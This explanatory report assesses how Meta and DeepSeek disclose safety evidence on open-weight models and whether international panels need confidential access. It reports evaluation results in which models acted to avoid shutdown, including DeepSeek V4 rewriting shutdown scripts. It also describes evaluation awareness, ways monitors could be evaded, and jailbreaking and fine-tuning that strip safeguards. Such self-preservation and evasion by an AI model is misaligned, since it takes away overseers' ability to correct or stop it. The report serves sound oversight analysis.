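# Can public safety reports by open-weight AI developers replace confidential disclosure to international scientific panels?

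## What do model cards, open weights and confidential disclosure each reveal?

An international scientific panel on AI is a group of experts from many countries that assesses the evidence on AI for governments. To judge what harm a particular model could do, the panel needs the results of tests on that model. The company that built the model owns most of those results, chooses which tests to run, and mostly decides who sees the results.

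The panel's position looks better for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers usually don't release the training data or training code with them. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have all released such models, though Meta's newest flagship and some Alibaba and Mistral models are closed. A panel could in principle test an open-weight model itself, without going through the company, and it can read whatever the company has published. A government might reasonably ask why the panel would also need confidential disclosure.

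### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to release an open-weight model and wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs a pre-release evaluation, which is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour that the developer runs or commissions before the model's release. Because the test concerns severe harm, it is also a dangerous-capability evaluation. The company writes 200 questions about the practical difficulties of growing and handling a pathogen, and tries them in three ways:

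- The model as users will receive it refuses 190 of the 200.
- A helpful-only model, meaning a version without training to refuse harmful requests, answers 110 correctly.
- The same helpful-only model answers 150 correctly after a month of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, computing time or further training.

The company also recruits 40 people with no training in biology. Half of them plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The group with the model does a little better, but with 20 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Under its frontier safety framework (its published rules linking test results to decisions about development and release), the company must not release the weights of a model that gives novices substantial help. Management decides that this model's help is not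 substantial. Two of the company's biologists disagree in writing, and the company publishes the weights.

These numbers are made up, but real test results can be similarly ambiguous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking such weapons. Safeguards are less reassuring when the weights are public, because users can remove them more easily and nobody can recall the model. The invented model's scores of 110 and 150 therefore matter more than its 190 refusals.

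### What a reader gets from each channel

A model card is a short public document, issued with a model, that describes the model, its intended use and how the developer tested it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, proposing one or two pages with nine sections that run from basic details and intended use to test results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper was mainly about models that work worse for some groups of people than for others. One of its two sample cards shows that a program for detecting smiles in photographs was especially prone to label older men as smiling when they were not. Such a card is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a product will work on the people it is meant for. People started looking to model cards for evidence about weapons much later.

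In the invented case, the card's only line on biology might be that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests. That line would be true, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals. The format allows this. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's integrity. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside other tools such as third-party audits.

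A safety report is a longer public document that gives the methods and results of a developer's risk tests and the reasons for its release decision. A good one for the invented model would include all three scores, the design of the novice trial and the rule that management applied. An outside statistician could point out that 20 people per group is too few to detect a modest effect, and a biologist could question the company's choice of threshold. The report therefore allows more scrutiny than the card, but the reader would still not have the 200 questions or the model's answers, and would hear about the two dissenting biologists only if the company chose to mention them.

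Some of these gaps would remain even if the company were entirely candid. The test questions and correct answers together amount to a guide to the difficult steps. Publishing them would also spoil the test, because later models may train on the answers and then score well from memory. Evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private to prevent this, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A responsible developer should therefore probably not publish some of its evidence at all, though it could show that evidence to a few people.

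Open weights let outsiders produce their own evidence. A university group could download the invented model, confirm the refusals and then train them away without anyone's permission. The result would be close to the company's helpful-only model, and the group could test it with its own biology questions. The group could also examine the model's internal activity, which some methods use to try to detect whether a model is being honest. Outsiders can apply these methods to a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access.

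But if the group gets a best score of 100 out of 200, it cannot tell whether the company also got 100 or reached 150 after a month of elicitation. A low score from a small team may reflect the team's budget more than the model's limits. The weights also contain no record of what management knew on the day of release. And the group starts work only after publication, too late for a worrying result to keep the model off the internet.

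Confidential disclosure means giving non-public evidence to a named recipient who has a duty not to publish it. Here the company could share the questions, the answers, the elicitation logs and the biologists' objection while it was still deciding whether to release the model. That timing is probably the strongest argument for confidential disclosure for open-weight models. But if the recipient has no right to ask for more, the company still selects the evidence, as it does for a public report, and fewer people can notice what is missing. Other scientists also cannot check the recipient's conclusions against documents they have not seen.

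None of these channels would supply a complete record of misuse, because the company behind a downloadable model often cannot see how people use it on their own machines.

### The two international assessments

Two international bodies are the obvious candidates to receive such evidence. The newer is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce a summary report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they may add briefs on particular themes. The resolution defines their task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

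The mandate excludes military AI, and the panel reads this as covering malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that it concerns the military domain. But the panel lists misuse by non-state actors among the subjects on which evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. In the biological example, a panel study of whether the invented model helps an amateur would therefore seem to be in scope, while a study of its value to a state weapons programme would not.

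The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had a preliminary report ready about three months later. The United Nations (2026) announced the report on 1 July and promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. It hosts the full text of the preliminary report on the panel's website.

The International AI Safety Report is older and has a narrower subject. It grew out of the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), preceded the first full edition of January 2025. The second and latest edition appeared in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report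 concentrates on risks from the most capable AI systems and draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it cannot assess the models of 2026. The series can be updated between editions, however. Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, issued an update on safeguards and risk management in November of that year.

Neither body can compel a company to hand over evidence. Resolution 79/325 allows the UN panel to consult outside experts informally and encourages the private sector to support its work. The only people whom the resolution obliges to disclose anything are the panel's own candidates and members, who must declare conflicts of interest. It sets out no procedure for receiving or protecting company secrets. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article for UN News, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. (The EU's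 scientific panel, which works alongside a regulator, is a different sort of body.)

The International AI Safety Report likewise synthesises existing research, and companies take part by commenting on drafts. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition include Meta but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Being listed as a reviewer does not mean that a company shared unpublished test results.

Both mandates could in theory expand. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. For now, any confidential disclosure by a company to either body would be voluntary.

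### How the UN panel describes its own position

In its preliminary report, the panel acknowledges that it and others can see little, and describes an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without rigorous independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". It adds that developers set the risk thresholds at which they restrict their own models, with no external verification.

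The panel and the International AI Safety Report both say that companies hold most of the evidence, but readers should not count the two assessments as independent confirmations. The panel cites the report's 2026 edition as the source for its passage on goodwill, and Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel. The claim is still plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues write, developers have commercial incentives to keep important information proprietary.

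On openness, the panel compares four ways of releasing a model:

| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is open | Nothing substantial | The final weights; others can adapt the model but not reproduce it | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | The whole development process |
| Control by third parties | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
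| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The table covers control under each arrangement, but not how much an outsider could learn about a model's dangers. The panel comes closer to that subject in a separate passage on open-source AI, where it argues that the transparency of such systems builds public trust because it permits outside oversight and auditing.

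That is a fair point, but the passage uses its terms more loosely than the table does. Its examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and models from Mistral. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but by the panel's own definitions most of them are open-weight, not open-source. Auditors get the finished model without the means to reproduce it. They can measure what it does today, but they cannot readily check whether the company filtered dangerous biology out of the training data or how thoroughly it looked for risks before release.

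Publication and confidential access therefore overlap only in part. Publication reduces the need for confidential access if a panel that already has a developer's safety report and the model's weights has less left to ask for. The claim that publication removes the need is much stronger, and it holds only if nothing that could change the panel's judgement stays inside the company. For the invented model, a thorough safety report and a competent outside test would go a long way towards reducing the need, but the panel would still require confidential access to the unpublished questions, the elicitation logs and the biologists' objection.

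## What does Meta publish about its tests before release?

Meta publishes far more about its tests than it did two years ago, but its most detailed safety reports cover closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download. It issued a short model card for Llama 4, which is open-weight, and a safety report of more than 150 pages for Muse Spark, a closed model launched in April 2026. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a later Muse Spark model. The reports on the earlier, closed versions leave out the tests that matter most for an open-weight release.

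### Llama 3 and the first framework

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, describes two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In the cyberattack study, 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using the largest Llama 3 model as well. In the chemical and biological weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, some with the internet alone and others with Llama 3 too. Meta found no significant uplift in either study.

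These results are more informative than a refusal rate because they show what people manage to do with the model. But the cyber study had 31 people in each skill group, so it could have missed a modest effect. A written plan also does not test whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

In February 2025 Meta published its general rules for release decisions, the *Frontier AI Framework*. According to Meta (2025), the company starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios describing how a particular kind of attacker could cause it, and lists the abilities a model would need to help. It then tests an early version of the model for those abilities. Training continues if the model lacks them; otherwise Meta runs closer tests, which may include uplift studies. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more testing or more safeguards.

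The framework covers three cyber outcomes:

- an automated break-in, from start to finish, at a large company that follows best security practice
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software, of a kind that would take human experts a month or more to find
- widespread economic damage from automated fraud

It also covers three chemical and biological ones:

- people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact
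- highly skilled groups obtain biological weapons as harmful as the worst known agents
- highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties

An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools. Meta then places the model in one of three tiers:

- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario. Meta can release it.
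- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not make any scenario achievable. Meta keeps it within a core research team and adds safeguards until the risk is moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts.

After rating a model critical, Meta would check whether other barriers remained between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and could move the model down to the high tier.

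Early critics thought the cyber thresholds were very high and the safeguards vague. Both complaints seem fair. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as one without which the scenario would not occur. Read literally, this definition would exempt a dangerous model as soon as a competitor released an equally dangerous one. The framework's examples of safeguards are fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening with geographic blocking, and staged release. Fine-tuning and filters in particular offer little protection once the weights are public. Critics also doubted that the high and critical tiers differ much in practice. If existing tools can't achieve an outcome, a model that brings it significantly closer may well be what makes it possible.

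The framework also has no numerical thresholds. Meta wrote that evaluation science was not yet robust enough to set them, and left the final judgement to senior managers. An outsider with every test score would therefore still not know which tier the model belonged in.

In the same document, Meta argued that releasing weights makes AI more transparent because the wider community can independently assess a model's capabilities and help improve the science of risk evaluation. It said it intended to continue releasing models openly. The argument is reasonable for capabilities, but Meta withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it worked out how to balance transparency with security.

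### A short card for Llama 4

Llama 4 came out two months later, in April 2025. Its model card describes tests of whether the models could help malicious actors with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but gives no scores. Meta concluded in one sentence that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes through cyberattacks. The card therefore resembles the uninformative one in the invented example, and it gives less detail about human testing than the Llama 3 paper. Yet Meta already had a framework that described in some detail how it would evaluate such risks.

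Meta published some of the missing numbers for its open model Llama 4 Maverick a year later, once it had a stronger closed model, Muse Spark, to compare it with. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives both models' scores on biology tests. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark 49.7%. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, Maverick scored 64.7% and Muse Spark 87.3%. The gap was much smaller on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, where Maverick scored 85.9% and Muse Spark 88.4%.

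### The rewritten framework of April 2026

Meta replaced its first set of rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. It unveiled Muse Spark the next day (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

The new framework addresses the main criticism of the old one. A model now reaches the high tier if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The old "uniquely enable" test now applies only to the critical tier. A model reaches that tier if it meets this test or if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, even before release.

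Meta also changed the meaning of "net new", though its change log omits this. The comparison is now with what people could do with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This matters a great deal for open-weight models because, under the old wording, each capable model on the internet could count as an existing tool and make the next one look less dangerous. The new wording prevents that when Meta selects outcomes. But the framework still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who may use existing AI models, so the problem could return when Meta measures a model's effect.

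Meta has also changed what it does once a model crosses a threshold. The label on the high tier went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the critical tier went from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations". This is probably a smaller retreat than the labels suggest, because the old framework also let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta now rates the model both before and after safeguards. A model can count as dangerous more easily than it could in 2025, and the release decision depends more on whether the safeguards work.

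The cyber outcomes now include attacks on organisations with security typical of their type, whereas the 2025 version included only attacks on those following best practice. The outcomes are also now limited to attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta also added a third domain, loss of control. By this it means that people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with significant influence on the world, and have no practical way of getting that control back. Since the ways this could end in catastrophe are hard to list, Meta looks at two safeguards that would probably have to fail first:

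- **Evaluation before deployment:** this could fail if AI speeds up AI research until new abilities arrive faster than Meta can test for them, or if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **Monitoring during operation:** this could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

For each, simple tests come first. One tests whether the model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. A model that passes such a test goes on to harder ones.

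The framework also includes some numbers. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each, Meta considers its cyber risk moderate or lower. For a model whose biology risk is above moderate, Meta's example of an acceptable result is refusing or safely answering at least 80% of prompts in a biosecurity test called BioTIER, and at least 40% under typical attempts to trick it. Critics can argue that these numbers are too lenient, which they could hardly do with the 2025 framework.

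Meta now promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, open or closed, which is the most important addition for readers outside the company. Frontier models are those likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models elsewhere, those at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous, and those above a threshold of training compute. The report must give evaluation results, methods, safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It should also state how much time and effort went into elicitation and how much access outside evaluators had. Meta may remove trade secrets, but should explain the removals as far as it safely can. It must also update a report when circumstances materially change the risk, and gives the example of a closed model that is later released openly.

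The framework sets extra requirements for open weights. Meta must assume that attackers can continue training the model, and must itself train the model in the relevant dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. These are the right tests for an open-weight model because they come closest to what a determined user could do after downloading it.

Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the tier, and either can approve a release. Fortune (2026) reports that the current chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also heads the unit that builds the models. He supervises the director's work. Meta has an internal compliance function and a board that oversees it, but the framework gives no outside body a veto.

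### What the Muse Spark report contains

The report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. It covers all three domains of the new framework, along with resistance to manipulation, honesty and other behaviour. Meta tested the standalone model, the Meta AI assistant with its additional protections, and a helpful-only model for cases where refusals would have hidden an ability.

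The chemical and biological results are the most revealing. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and about as well as other leading models. Because this knowledge has many legitimate uses, Meta and the consultancy Faculty wrote 44 more tasks about the specific obstacles that usually stop an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a set of answers "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the points on average and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%.

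The helpful-only model reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. (The report's text gives the biological result as 53%, but its chart shows 8 of 16, or 50%.) Meta acknowledges that these results are a lower bound because the model had no tools in the tests. A separate group of consultants reviewed a sample of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a threat scenario, and rated its chemical and biological risk before safeguards as high.

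This is much better evidence than the Llama 4 card offers, and Meta is frank about its weaknesses. The experts disagreed about task design, marking and what score would matter in the real world. They disagreed so much about which mistakes would ruin an attack that Meta left these "critical failures" out of the published scores. The public report does not show how many answers contained such a mistake. If many did, the headline results would overstate the danger.

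Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it calls only A, B and C. Model A matched Muse Spark on planning and did slightly better on biology (9 of 16) and slightly worse on chemistry (8 of 15). So by Meta's measure, in April 2026 anyone could already download a model about as useful to an attacker as the one Meta rated high. Meta may have had good reasons not to name Model A publicly, but the name would be valuable to an international scientific panel and easy to share in confidence.

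Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower. The assistant refused 98.0% of BioTIER's harmful prompts, well above the framework's minimum. It refused 86.7% and 94.3% of the questions that experts had marked for refusal in two harder biology tests. Meta also monitors for persistent misuse but does not fully describe how, because the details could help people evade the monitoring.

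The moderate rating applies only to Muse Spark inside Meta AI. Meta did not test the effects of malicious retraining because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of new biological weapons until a future deployment required one. Both choices are defensible for a chat assistant, but they mean the rating provides almost no information about the risk of releasing the weights.

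In the other two domains, Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower even before safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, on the first attempt, but completed none of ten full attacks across several machines. For loss of control, Meta tested the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful acts, for example to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark behaved harmfully 47.7% of the time, close to the framework's illustrative limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0%. Meta published that limit the day before the launch, so it may well have known the score when it chose the number. The public documents do not settle this, but dated internal drafts would.

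The biosecurity group SecureBio supplied tests and advised on the chemical and biological work along with Deloitte, Faculty and Frontier Design. Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of tests that University of Maryland researchers developed with Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Wang co-founded Scale AI. This outside expertise is useful, but most of it went into tests that Meta ran and interpreted itself.

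The evaluation company Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. In Meta's own follow-up, the model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of the three measured dangerous capabilities. If private tests are harder for models to recognise, their results deserve more trust, but the public is also less able to check them.

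### The June and July reports

Meta published two more reports that summer, both on closed models. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers an updated model that outside developers can connect to their own tools through an application programming interface (API), while Meta keeps the weights.

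| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 28 April 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
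| Risk after safeguards, all domains | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Virology troubleshooting test | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Cybench, first attempt | 65.4% | Not repeated | 92.9% |

The June report adds little new evidence. Meta repeated the tests that it thought extra reasoning might affect. It assumed that Contemplating's hacking ability was the same as Muse Spark's because users of the chat assistant could not attach the necessary tools. Meta again left out malicious retraining.

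The July report is more significant, mainly because of its cyber finding. Muse Spark 1.1 solved nearly all of the Cybench tasks and reproduced 59.0% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, up from 43.5%. It was still poor at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding in 5 of 869 tasks under a two-hour limit. Meta adopted the high rating as a precaution because its tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous, though it did not claim to have shown that it was. A cautious developer ought to treat ambiguous results this way.

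The July report covers biology in less detail than the April one. Meta refers back to the 44 attack-related tasks without giving new results for them. It keeps the high rating for the first two chemical and biological outcomes and gives no rating for the third, new biological weapons. Yet Meta wrote in April that skill with biological design software mattered most where a model could use such tools directly, for instance through an API. Version 1.1 has an API, and its average on the relevant test rose to 55.2.

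Even the size of that rise is hard to establish. The July report gives the original Muse Spark's average as 39.2, but the April report gave it as 46.2. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a change in the test set-up. If the model were open-weight, an outside laboratory that obtained the test could rerun it to check, but only Meta can rerun it on Muse Spark.

### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

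Wang gave a safety explanation in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* summarises him as saying that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release. His account is some evidence, because the framework makes him one of the two people who decide, and it is consistent with the high rating in the April report.

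Meta may also have had commercial reasons for the closed release. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, links the release to Meta's product plans and its wish to compete for business customers, and notes that Meta was already offering a private preview of an API. Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that rivals had earned more by selling access to closed models than Meta did by giving models away. With this incentive, Meta might have closed the model whatever its tests had found.

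Meta's safety report does not help much in choosing between these explanations. It justifies putting Muse Spark into Meta AI but does not assess an open release that Meta considered and rejected. If biological risk was decisive, Meta presumably has some record of how it weighed that risk, such as early test results or an estimate of what retraining could achieve. A panel would need that record to learn how a major developer decides when weights are too dangerous to publish.

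The safety explanation and the commercial one could also both be true. Meta still planned to release open models when it closed this one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, Ars Technica reported.

### Open weights again

Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. It is a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, trained partly on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Nolan attributes the release to Zuckerberg's wish for American open models to compete with Chinese ones and to Meta's need to regain momentum and reassure investors. Models this small may fall outside Meta's definition of frontier AI, in which case the framework would not require a preparedness report for them.

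Two months later, on 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. The model is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's strongest model still appears to be closed. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta ranks Muse Spark Open below Muse Wonder, which came out the same week, and counts only Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open-weight models in the series.

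Muse Spark Open is hard to reconcile with Wang's explanation unless something changed between April and October. Version 1.1 was more capable than the model he said was too risky to open, and Meta rated it high on biology and possibly high on hacking. Version 1.2 is its successor. Under the framework, Meta could release the weights only if version 1.2 stayed below the high tier before safeguards, or if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate even against people who retrain the model. The first condition seems unlikely, though possible if Meta removed dangerous material from the training data. Meeting the second would be an impressive technical result, because the protections Meta relied on for the closed versions were mainly refusals and user monitoring, which do little once people can download the weights. Retraining is also a realistic attack, since PyTorch advertises support for fine-tuning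 and reinforcement learning as part of the release.

The framework calls for a preparedness report on a release like this one, and the April, June and July reports cannot replace it. The most important number in the preparedness report would be the model's score on the 44 attack-related tasks after Meta had done its best to retrain the model for them. Meta could publish that score and describe the retraining effort without revealing the tasks. A panel would then have much less to request in confidence, mainly the tasks themselves and the model's answers. If Meta does not publish the score, the panel should request it first.

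## What has DeepSeek published about safety since its first major releases?

DeepSeek has published far more about how it builds its models than about the harm they could do. Its most substantial in-house safety results are for R1, an open-weight model, and appeared eight months after the model's release. In late 2026, the company commissioned an outside assessment of a newer model and published rules for deciding when to release weights.

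### The first two technical reports

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes the architecture in enough detail for other engineers to copy much of it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token (a short piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and says this excludes earlier research and experiments.

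The only limitations listed in the V3 report are that the model needs a lot of hardware to run and could generate text faster. The report's only safety score comes from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. V3 scored 87.0 in the safety category, against 91.1 for the better of two versions of the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score suggests that V3 is fairly good at recognising a safe answer, but it doesn't measure how V3 would respond to someone who wanted help with a weapon.

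R1 followed in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek trained it. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. The paper gives the full formula and reports scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The original version has a section on unsuccessful attempts but none on safety.

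This openness helps safety research somewhat, because outsiders can repeat the method and study its effects. But a panel could not tell from either document whether DeepSeek had tested either model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

DeepSeek also released the weights of R1-Zero, an earlier experiment. Its training rewarded only correct answers and the right format, with no separate stage to teach it to refuse harmful requests. R1-Zero is therefore fairly close to a helpful-only model, which other developers usually keep internal. Releasing it helps outside testers, and also anyone else who wants a model with few refusals.

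### What the peer-reviewed version added

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. It includes an ethics and safety statement that the original lacks, which DeepSeek probably added in response to the review. DeepSeek also became more candid about training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's acknowledgement that some web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

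In the safety statement, DeepSeek admits two weaknesses. The first is that people can jailbreak R1, meaning trick it into ignoring its rules, and get dangerous content such as plans for making explosives. According to DeepSeek, R1's stronger reasoning gives such plans "better operational feasibility and executability". This admission is surprisingly frank, since reasoning is the model's main selling point, but the statement includes no estimate of how much that reasoning helps an attacker. The second weakness is that anyone can fine-tune the public weights in ways that damage the model's protections.

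DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety as moderate by the standards of leading models, and comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. With the company's risk control system switched on, the rating rises to "superior". (Meta uses "moderate" for a level of risk, so the two companies' labels are not comparable.) The paper also describes some of the safety training, in which DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts to build a reward model, a program that scores the model's answers.

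Only the lower safety rating applies to downloaded copies of R1, because the risk controls are part of DeepSeek's own service. Even that rating is probably too high for those copies, given DeepSeek's warning about fine-tuning.

The tests in the statement measure how readily R1 produces harmful material, but not how much that material would help an attacker, which Meta's uplift studies for Llama 3 tried to measure. The results appeared eight months after R1's weights became public, too late to affect the release. Companies building products on R1 could still learn about its risks from them.

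### A report of unpublished tests

In the same month, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks, the severe harms that the most capable models might cause. DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, relayed the story and noted that the evaluation's scope and timing were unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed.

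If the account is correct, DeepSeek had evidence about severe risks that it chose not to publish, and an international scientific panel would have good reason to ask for it. But a single anonymous account is weak evidence. "Frontier risk evaluation" could mean months of work with biologists and security experts or a few days with public benchmarks. A panel would first need to find out which.

### V4 and the return to technical detail

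DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two open-weight versions, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 285 billion. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. It contains no safety test results and no section on risk; the closest material is a description of how the company removes personal information from its data.

The card's entry for an acceptable use policy refers API users to DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the weights, it gives only the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that doesn't prohibit any particular use.

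The card therefore contains less about safety than the R1 paper did seven months earlier. *DeepSeek V4*, an anonymous online review written three days after the launch, reports that V4's longer technical report doesn't discuss safety either. The review is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the card. On 13 August DeepSeek released the weights of an updated model, V4-Pro-0813, and NVIDIA's page for it still refers readers to the V4 technical report.

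DeepSeek then commissioned the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI to assess the August model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. It agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

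This is a big improvement on the V4 card because outsiders now have dangerous-capability results that DeepSeek paid for. Concordia AI concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas. Some findings are unflattering, which makes the claim of independence more credible. In tests without guardrails, for example, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails.

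The assessment is still a poor substitute for a pre-release evaluation. It came out 15 weeks after the weights. Concordia AI also worked only through an API, so it could test the model without its filters but could not retrain it, which a determined user could do. DeepSeek could have given the assessors the same API access confidentially before August.

### The rules of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, a frontier safety framework. The policy applies separately to open weights and to DeepSeek's hosted services, so a model that passes for hosted use may still fail for release as open weights. It covers the same kinds of risk as Concordia AI's assessment.

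DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. As Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes them, the tiers depend on what other models can already do:

- L1 is for models weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can release the weights after a standard safety assessment.
- L2 is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier. DeepSeek must compare the risk with its red lines, reduce it where necessary and get approval from its ethics committee.
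- L3 is for models at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek can release the weights only if an internal written record shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

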